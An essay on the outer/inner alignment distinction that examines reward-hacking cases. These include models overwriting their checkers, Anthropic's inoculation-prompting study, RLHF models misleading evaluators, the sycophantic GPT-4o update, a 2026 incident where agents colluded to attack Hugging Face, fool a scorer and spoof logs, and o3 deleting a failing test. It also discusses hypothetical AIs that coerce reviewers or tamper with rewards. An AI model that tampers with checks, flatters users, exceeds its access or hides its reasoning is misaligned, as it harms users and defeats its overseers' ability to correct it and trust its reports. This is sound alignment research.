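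These results show that rewards can teach tampering when the checker is easy to access, whereas Ngo expects it to usually be too complex to learn unless an agent already has bad goals. But tampering did not emerge in six of Khalifa's eight cases, and controlling a large company's training process would be much harder than overwriting a file.

The experiments also resemble a small version of Shah's farm. An altered checker rewards useless code that the original checker would not have rewarded. The failure is outer if the objective is whatever the checker returns, but inner if the objective is the original checker's verdict. Under Shah's own test, the failure is outer on either reading because the tampering, unlike in the farm, earned rewards during training.

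### When the prompt allows the exploit

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025) studies models that learn to cheat in training. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one kind of bad behaviour also produces others that nobody rewarded. Anders and Alex attribute this to associations the model forms when it first learns from large amounts of text. If cheating appears alongside other misconduct in that text, rewarding cheating may also strengthen the other misconduct.

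The Anthropic researchers found that the same exploitable rewards had different effects when the prompt described the exploit as acceptable. This method, called inoculation prompting, is meant to let a model cheat in training without learning that it is the kind of system that breaks rules.

Suppose two coding assistants are trained with different prompts. The first is asked for a working program, and the second is also told that any trick that passes the tests is fine. Both discover a line of code that fakes a pass, and both get a reward of 1 for it. By Shah's test, that reward was bad feedback for the first assistant, because it went against its instructions, but good feedback for the second, because its instructions allowed the trick. If both assistants later lie to users about something else, the first failure is at least partly outer and the second is inner, even though the reward program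 was identical.

The reward in this case is a program, and everyone can see what it returned, so choosing between the idealised and physical readings does not settle the case. The difference lies in how the model generalised from the reward. Ngo's definition is based on causes, and here a developer could have prevented the lies by correcting the rewards or, to some extent, by changing the prompt. Shah thought mixed causes like these would make it hard to name a main one.

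According to Anders and Alex, the Anthropic study found some emergent misalignment even with inoculation prompting, and the models still cheated after training. They think Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, probably had this kind of training too, and that it still cheats on impossible tasks. One possible reason is that the prompt always permits cheating, so the model isn't rewarded for reading that part and may learn to cheat whatever the prompt says. If a model misbehaves less after such training, it may have learned to respect what users allow, or simply to connect cheating with certain wording, and the result doesn't show which.

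### Approval and correctness

When a task has a correct answer that a judge might miss, researchers can measure how far people's approval departs from correctness. Wen and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks, question answering and programming, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They concluded that training on an imperfect reward had led the models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the answer was wrong.

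They checked this by training with what they treated as a perfect reward, given only for correct answers in the question task and only for programs that passed every test in the programming task. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question task, the model had no incentive to explain its answers well. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators marked the answers "unsure".

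How well training went therefore depends on whether it is measured by approval or correctness. On the physical reading, the objective is the evaluators' actual approval, so a model that wins approval with a persuasive wrong answer meets the objective, and the failure is outer. On the idealised reading, the failure is inner, because informed evaluators would have rejected the answer. By Shah's test, the failure is outer wherever the training reward favoured the misleading answer.

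But the idealised judgement can differ from the answer key. An evaluator who knew the right answer might still give a low score to a correct response with a useless explanation, because people often want to understand an answer as well as receive it. Some low scores for correct responses may therefore reflect a reasonable preference instead of an error. The developers would have to decide whether their objective covers explanations before they could say how far the evaluators had departed from it.

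The models in this study are now old, so the effect's size may well have changed. More recent experiments often replace the human judge with a language model, and the departures can be extreme. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which 94.26 percent of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve responses that began that way. In another experiment, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

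An empty response is an easy case for the idealised reading, because a judge informed in any sensible way would not rate it a good answer. Wording can also affect reward more subtly. When researchers rephrased the responses of a model trained against an automatic grader of reasoning steps, 43 percent of its gain in reward disappeared, so part of the gain had come from style.

A model that writes persuasive wrong answers might be trying to win approval, or it might have learned a writing style that evaluators happened to reward. Researchers could test this by telling the model, truthfully, that its evaluator already has the answer key. A model that was bluffing to win approval should stop, while one writing that way out of habit would probably continue. Even if the model stopped, this would not show whether it wanted approval for its own sake or for another reason.

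### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also encouraged their anger, doubts and rash decisions, which OpenAI recognised as a possible danger to mental health.

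Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the new signal weakened the influence of OpenAI's other reward models.

Mixing signals in this way can change which reply is best even if every signal stays the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 on the older signals and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If w is the weight on user ratings and 1 − w is the weight on the older signals, the totals are:

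honest reply: 0.9 − 0.3w

flattering reply: 0.7 + 0.2w

The honest reply wins when w, the weight on user feedback, is below 0.4, and the flattering one wins when w is above it. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that what users reward was only part of the objective, and someone at OpenAI had to choose how much it counted.

On the physical reading, the objective was this mixture, including the ratings as users gave them. If it favoured flattery, the failure is outer. The idealised reading could instead define the objective as what users would say after some weeks of following the model's advice. Many would presumably regret having approved of it, so the ratings, which users gave to single replies before any later effects, measured a sound objective poorly and the failure is inner. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first explanation, fits either reading. It said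 that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

If the extra ratings did reward flattering replies, the failure is an outer alignment failure by Shah's test on both readings, and the practical advice is to change the feedback. This classification seems the most useful here because developers can act on it without deciding what an ideal user would think.

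Before the release, some testers felt that the updated model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it after users responded well in comparisons with the previous version. Those comparisons and the training signal both relied on immediate reactions, and an evaluation is unlikely to reveal an error in the reward if its judges make the same error.

This account is OpenAI's own diagnosis, published within a week of the release. Because the company withdrew the whole update, the withdrawal does not show how much the ratings contributed on their own. The model may have learned to seek the user's approval, or it may have learned a warm, agreeable manner with no further purpose, and either could produce sycophancy.

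### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation of computer-security skills attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators learned in six days at OpenAI. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

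noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators concluded the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents also spent days working together on ways to make the scorer accept cheats.

As with the altered checkers, whether an accepted cheat counts as a success depends on whether success means satisfying the scorer or showing the skill that the evaluation was designed to measure. But an evaluation's scores need not be used to train the model, so the scorer is not automatically the agents' training objective. An agent that satisfied the scorer may have done badly by the rewards used to train it.

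Classifying the failure requires knowing what earlier training rewarded. If earlier scorers often accepted cheats, the agents learned from bad feedback, and the failure is at least partly outer by Shah's test. If those scorers rewarded only honest work and the agents still developed a tendency to investigate how scorers operate, the failure is inner. Ngo's test also requires knowing whether the original reward process would have approved of an attack on another company. That may depend on whether the process includes the staff who would have discovered the attack.

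METR has called for investigations that could settle some of this. It wants investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned remedies address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

The motive the investigators identified does not establish what the agents ultimately wanted. An agent might study a scorer because it wants a high score, because it wants to do the task properly and believes the scorer defines the task, or because it has a general habit of finding out what counts as success, as in Cohen's example of the unfamiliar games.

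The agents' written reasoning provides more evidence than their actions alone, but it is not fully reliable. noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt mentions attempts to tamper with logs. Complete records of the earlier rewards could show whether the agents had received any for cheating, but they would not show whether the agents had learned to aim for the score itself or for what they thought it measured.

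## Whether to keep the distinction

Shah concluded from his quiz that researchers should not try to classify every failure as outer or inner. He accepts that some cases, such as CoastRunners and CoinRun, are clear, and he does not object to calling a training algorithm the "outer" optimiser and a network that does its own optimising the "inner" one. Beyond that, he thinks the two ideas are useful mainly for structuring a plan to build an aligned system. People making such a plan can still choose the objective, so they don't have to work out what it was, as they would when classifying a past failure.

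### Planning with two steps or three

Paul Christiano described a two-step plan on AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on risks from AI. In the outer alignment step, developers would find an objective that captures what people want well enough, and ideally one that measures exactly how good it would be to deploy a system with a given behaviour. In the inner alignment step, they would build a system that has internalised that objective, or at least one that optimises for nothing else.

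Christiano did not think anyone could look at a system and say which part was outer alignment and which was inner. He also suspected that after researchers had solved the many problems involved, it would be unclear which solutions had dealt with which kind of alignment. He worked on outer alignment mostly as a warm-up for the whole problem.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether the objective was something for the system to adopt or a way of ranking systems. Christiano admitted that he was equivocating. The developers' objective ranks whole systems or their behaviour, and the hope is that the system will adopt some reflection of it for choosing actions. With human feedback, the objective the system adopts can easily differ from the one used to rank it. Developers might rank systems by what free reviewers would say about everything the systems do, but a system trained on such verdicts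 could learn to choose actions by predicting either what free reviewers would say or the next click.

Christiano later clarified how good the objective has to be, in comments on a draft of Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. In the states the system can reach, the reward has to correlate with each action's value to people, so that the system cannot predict where the two diverge. The reward does not have to equal that value.

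This standard works well for random feedback. A faulty button that reverses one verdict in five meets the standard, provided every policy gets the same number of verdicts, because no system can tell which verdicts the button will reverse. Reviewers who trust any patch that comes with a confident note don't meet it, because a system can predict and exploit that mistake. Coerced merges are a problem only if the system can coerce people.

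Christiano prefers to distinguish between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. When the stakes are low, retraining can correct the system's mistakes, so a good reward function should be enough for a good outcome. The remaining task is to build a system that never causes a catastrophe, assuming the developers could recognise one.

He likes this division because the low-stakes assumption describes the environment and not the algorithm. Researchers who instead assume that a system will internalise its objective are assuming a "magical ingredient", and are then likely to produce proposals that rely mostly on it.

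Under the low-stakes assumption, the system that writes pull requests can't capture its reviewers in a few quick steps. The idealised and physical readings then agree about much more of what the system can do, although they can still differ if it gradually makes reviewers careless. The farm belongs to the high-stakes half of the problem, where the developers must already regard it as a catastrophe regardless of the feedback the captives give.

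That half also includes rare failures in familiar situations. Christiano imagined a system that starts killing people in one out of every quadrillion decisions, though its average performance would look excellent. Even a failure that occurs once in a million decisions has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing among 10,000 reviewed decisions, so more accurate reviewers would hardly help.

Shah's alternative plan has three steps:

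1. Choose a definition of good feedback.
2. Create a process that gives good feedback on any situation and action.
3. Find new situations in which the system would act badly, and fix the problem by adding them to training or by changing how the system generalises.

The second step resembles outer alignment and the third resembles inner alignment, but Shah would avoid both terms because he thinks they mislead people. He would rather ask what the model knows that its overseers do not, how good the feedback is, and which situations the training data cover.

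This plan requires developers to decide in advance whether a coerced merge earns a reward. Suppose they decide it does not, and stage coerced reviews in a simulation. Programmers outside the simulation, whom nobody is threatening, can judge what the system does there. Their actual feedback is also the feedback of free reviewers, so the two readings agree about that situation. Developers can repeat this for other situations, but the readings may still disagree about any that nobody thought to stage.

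Turner warns that training on staged situations can backfire. Suppose an AI that cares about people wrongly believes that someone is dying outside the laboratory and that there is no time to ask permission to leave. If it leaves to help and the developers penalise it for leaving, the penalty may weaken its motive to help people in danger, which the developers wanted it to have. Turner presents this as a theoretical concern, but it shows that feedback can follow the developers' rule correctly and still change the AI's motives in a way they didn't want.

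### Maximising the reward process that exists

In *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*, Chris Leong attributes part of the disagreement to a change in what people use the terms for. Outer alignment originally meant writing a reward function that captured all human values, for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could act in any domain. A system with one narrow job seems to need only a reward for doing that job well.

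Leong describes an AI that is rewarded for correct answers and kidnaps people to make them ask it easy questions. A penalty for kidnapping would have prevented this, which suggests that the reward function was at fault. But the reward was right for answering questions, and many people feel that the system should have learned not to kidnap anyone even without a special rule. Leong thinks the reward function would plainly be incomplete for an AGI. The system that writes pull requests raises the same difficulty, because its reward covers a narrow task and it fails far outside that task.

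A commenter replied that "outer" and "inner" have two reasonable meanings that people mix up, and Leong agreed that this was probably a better way to clear up the confusion. In one meaning, the terms describe threats. Outer misalignment is the threat that problematic rewards lead to catastrophe, and inner misalignment is the threat that catastrophe happens whether or not the rewards are problematic, because the AI pursues undesirable objectives.

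As a threat, outer misalignment includes cases where bad feedback produced a dangerous system, even if the developers' oversight would have caught the dangerous act itself. So it does not matter how the feedback process would have scored the farm. The programmers in Shah's scenarios rewarded only useful code, so both scenarios are examples of the inner threat. If bored raters click at random and this strengthens a dangerous habit, the threat is outer, unless the habit would have led to disaster anyway.

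Developers do not have to address each threat with the matching kind of alignment. The commenter's example is AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Securing the reviewers' accounts and watching for threats could stop the farm without changing the system's goals.

The terms can also describe the two parts of a safety proposal. Outer alignment then requires a way of providing rewards that would lead to good enough outcomes if the actual AI maximised them as well as it could. Inner alignment requires that the AI robustly tries to maximise those rewards, including in new circumstances.

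The phrase "to the best of its abilities" makes outer alignment depend on what the AI can do. Suppose reviewers acting freely merge 95 percent of useful patches and 10 percent of useless ones, but merge everything when coerced. A system that can only submit code maximises its reward by writing useful patches, so the process is outer aligned for that system. It is not outer aligned for a system that can take hostages, because that system can get more reward by coercing the reviewers.

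This relative standard is easier to meet than one that covers every possible AI. Evaluators need the information this system has, and the system could help provide it. But a process that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor.

The proposal comes close to choosing the physical reading, because the AI has to maximise the rewards that an actual process provides. Developers still have to decide what that process includes. If a server issues the reward at the moment of a merge, coerced merges count. If it issues the reward a month later, after independent auditors have confirmed that nobody was under threat, coerced merges don't count unless the system can also deceive or capture the auditors. When developers design the process, they aim to match the judgement of free and informed reviewers. The proposal therefore settles most of the objective, but developers must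 write rules for when reviewers are missing or no longer independent.

### Turner's case for dropping both terms

Turner argues against the whole strategy of finding an objective that captures what people want, training on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. He calls finding such an objective "robust grading", because the objective must still give the right scores when a very capable system searches for ways to score highly.

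Suppose developers want diamonds and grade each plan by how many diamonds an extremely intelligent person would expect it to produce. An agent that cares only about this grade, and not about diamonds, would prefer a plan that fools the person into expecting a huge number to a plan that produces a large number of real ones. Turner is 95 percent confident that objectives of this kind will always have such loopholes. He adds that researchers have not found a safe objective even for copying a single strawberry and then doing nothing else.

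In an appendix, he argues that outer alignment is impossible if it means building a physical procedure that gives high numbers only when good things happen. An agent that can act on the world could raise any such procedure's number by altering the apparatus. A penalty for tampering may not help if the agent plans far enough ahead. Suppose honest work earns 1 point a day, while tampering loses 1,000 points once and then earns 100 a day. After a year, the honest agent has 365 points and the tampering agent has 35,500.

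This argument assumes that the reward can still increase. If rewards have a maximum and honest work already earns it, tampering gains nothing. But with random feedback, honest work seldom earns the maximum on average. If reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of useful patches, honest work averages 0.95 out of a possible 1.00, and an agent that cared only about the average reward could close that gap by taking control of the reviews. So on the physical reading, random errors that do no lasting harm to an ordinary learner can still give a very capable maximiser a reason to tamper.

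Turner doesn't think that training usually produces such a maximiser. His second criticism is that a reward changes a network and does not have to describe what the designers want. In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, he answers a reader who could not see how reward could shape an AI's thinking without being a true measure of alignment. His example is teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer rewards the dog for lifting its front paws slightly. Nobody values slightly lifted paws, but rewarding them helps the dog learn to stand.

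If developers use rewards like this, the choice between the idealised and physical readings matters much less. Only the rewards people actually issued changed the network. If someone rewrote the reward function between two training updates and restored it before the second, the trained network would be the same. To explain how the system came to build the farm, Turner would look at which verdicts it received, when, and what they strengthened.

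The timing matters because a system's early training affects what it experiences later. Turner imagines an agent that likes sweets and decides never to visit a dentist. It never collects reward data from a dentist's office, while an agent with different early experiences might. He therefore doubts that Hubinger's phrase "infinite data" has a clear meaning in reinforcement learning. He also expects good feedback to matter most in the early and middle stages of training. By the time a superintelligent system had captured its reviewers, it could switch off further updates or set its own rewards, so how their clicks were scored would hardly matter.

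Turner's third criticism is that an AI need not care only about its training objective, just as people do not care only about reward. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to activate his brain's reward system, although past rewards shaped the values he acts on. Turner contrasts him with a woman in a 1986 medical report who stimulated her own brain through an electrode for whole days and neglected her family. He concludes that human values come from inner alignment failures, and that developers who insist on inner alignment rule out the only process known to have produced such values.

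He estimates that the evidence from humans is worth only about one bit, which roughly doubles the odds against the outer and inner framework. People also differ from neural networks in their innate drives, their upbringing and much else. Still, the example shows that a mind can have decent values without caring only about its rewards.

### What survives the criticism

Turner criticised some of the things researchers have called outer and inner alignment more than others. Hubinger had already acknowledged part of the problem. He wrote that the biggest mistake in formulating the terms was to presume that developers would build an aligned model by finding an aligned loss function and then a model that optimises for it. Since 2021 he has described the terms as parts of a "training story", an account of what kind of model developers want and why their training should produce it.

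In private, Hubinger gave Turner a looser definition, under which developers want a model that has the goal the reward function describes. Turner tested it with a case of human feedback in which a person watches an AI through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it seems to reach a gold coin by solving a maze. The AI could fool this person by covering the glass with a convincing video. Turner suggested that this would not matter if training had produced an AI that cared about gold coins, because it would have no interest in fooling anyone. He then wrote Hubinger's side of the conversation, which Hubinger approved as a fair representation. In it, Hubinger agrees in principle but expects developers to need more feedback in practice, to rule out an interest in silver coins and possibly to discourage deception.

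That definition is close to the idealised reading, since the goal is the gold coin and not the button. It also removes the need for a reward process that nobody could ever fool. But someone still has to establish which goal the feedback was meant to convey, in this case that the person behind the glass meant gold coins and not metal discs or things that look like gold coins.

One reader accepted Turner's account of how rewards work but not his optimism. The reader argued that if rewards do not determine a system's values, developers have even less control over them, and alignment becomes harder. Turner agrees that nobody yet knows how to predict which values a series of rewards will produce, and calls this the main bottleneck. He shows that a perfect objective may be unnecessary, but does not provide a reliable alternative.

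Another commenter argued that Turner's approach would also need robust feedback, because an AI that is still learning keeps meeting new situations, where it must still be rewarded for diamonds. The commenter worried that the AI's values could shift slightly because of systematic classification errors, a grader occasionally mistaking cubic zirconium for a diamond, or frozen software giving the wrong rewards for a few minutes. Turner replied that what matters is the rewards the AI actually receives, not whether some imaginable input would get an absurdly high score.

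Both points are sound. The zirconium is a systematic error and does more harm than the frozen software, which mostly adds noise. But correcting either does not require knowing how the grader would score situations that never arise. On Turner's account, then, developers still need feedback that is right on average in the situations training covers. This is a much weaker requirement than robust grading, but it is still hard to meet with human reviewers.

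Turner himself thinks it is sometimes reasonable to reward the desired outcome and ignore how learning works. His example is chess, where the whole board is visible and a program can tell who won. There is no such test for whether a pull request is useful. The shortcut of treating a system as an optimiser of its reward is therefore safest where a program computes the reward, and in those cases researchers already agree about what is outer and what is inner.

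### Fitting the reward too closely or too loosely

Byrnes still uses both terms, but in 2025 he added another way to describe the problem. In the type of AI he studies, learning gradually "sculpts" a system's desires into a better prediction of future reward. He warns in *Reward Function Design* that desires can be over-sculpted, fitting the reward so closely that they include its errors, as in his kidnapping example. They can also be under-sculpted, so that they depend too much on what the system happened to learn first and on how it extends unfinished concepts to new situations.

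Byrnes thinks it would be too crude a remedy to stop changing the system's desires altogether after a certain amount of training, though developers might selectively prevent some kinds of change. He does not claim to have solved the problem.

Random feedback makes it hard to choose when to stop training. Suppose reviewers catch 95 percent of a system's false notes, independently of one another. After 10 false notes, the chance that they have caught every one is about 60 percent. After 40 it is 13 percent, and after 100 it is below 1 percent. Stopping early therefore improves the chance that the system has never been rewarded for lying. But 10 examples may be too few for it to learn what counts as a lie, so it might still mislead people in ways the examples did not cover.

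This differs from ordinary statistical overfitting, where a model learns accidents of a small sample and more data helps. With more data, the system would learn more accurately that reviewers miss 5 percent of false notes. If some kinds of lies are easier to miss, it would also learn which ones, so collecting more feedback can fix under-sculpting and make over-sculpting worse.

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to illustrate what he would like to achieve. An all-powerful being offers him a series of secret deals. The first would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV, and he would accept it. By the tenth day, the deal is to vaporise a planet of billions of peaceful aliens so that his spouse gets a small bubble tea. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know. An AI that had repeatedly earned rewards by breaking rules without getting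 caught might have learned to accept such deals.

Byrnes thinks these deals would in fact have consequences for him, because he believes human moral drives respond to thoughts as well as actions. For example, people get a small reward from imagining that their friends would admire what they are doing, so they still get feedback when nobody is watching. He hopes something similar could work for AI, but developers would need to read a system's thoughts well enough to reward the right ones.

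His account doesn't require deciding which reading gives the true objective. It compares the system's desires with the rewards the process would issue, and uses the designers' intentions to judge whether a closer fit would be good. It also suggests how to change training next. A system that has not yet learned what reviewers reject needs more updates, while one that has started to exploit their mistakes needs fewer updates or better reviewers. But developers who cannot observe a system's desires may be unable to tell which it needs.

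### How researchers use the words

In the same December 2025 post, Byrnes also listed Goodhart's law (the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it) as a near-synonym for outer misalignment, and he equated inner misalignment with goal misgeneralisation. He warned that some of these terms have several conflicting definitions.

The discussion under Leong's post shows that informal usage can vary widely. One reader took outer alignment to mean that an AI knows what people want, and inner alignment to mean that it cares. Leong corrected this, saying that any sufficiently powerful AI will know what people want it to do. Another participant claimed that inner misalignment basically doesn't happen in practice, and someone answered with DeepMind's examples of agents that learned the wrong goal from correct rewards. These examples show that inner misalignment can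 occur, but they don't show that AI systems are likely to scheme, which was the main subject of the sceptic's supporting argument.

Some recent plans for alignment divide the problem differently. *Giving AIs safe motivations* presents a four-step framing and gives Ryan Greenblatt and Josh Clymer particular credit for it. Its author used to find it hard to imagine what solving the alignment problem would involve, and found that distinct parts with clear relationships made this easier. Christiano and Shah see much the same benefit in dividing the work, and it does not depend on the names "outer" and "inner".

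The term "reward hacking" has become more common, and its meaning has widened. Anthropic's November 2025 study and Redwood Research's 2026 spillway proposal both use it in their titles and are about cheating that earns rewards in training. But people also use it for cheating after training has ended. Byrnes objects to this wider use in *steve2152's shortform*. The CoastRunners boat did get a high score for going round in circles, but he asks what objective OpenAI's model o3 is scoring highly on when it deletes a test during deployment so that its code no longer fails.

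He suggests more literal descriptions, such as "lying and cheating" or "loophole-finding". Their advantage is that a user can apply them after seeing only what the model did. To call the test's deletion reward hacking in the older sense, someone would have to find an objective that scores it highly, and o3 may have received no reward for it. The training process might have rewarded the deletion if the graders checked only whether any tests failed, but a programmer who saw it presumably would not have.
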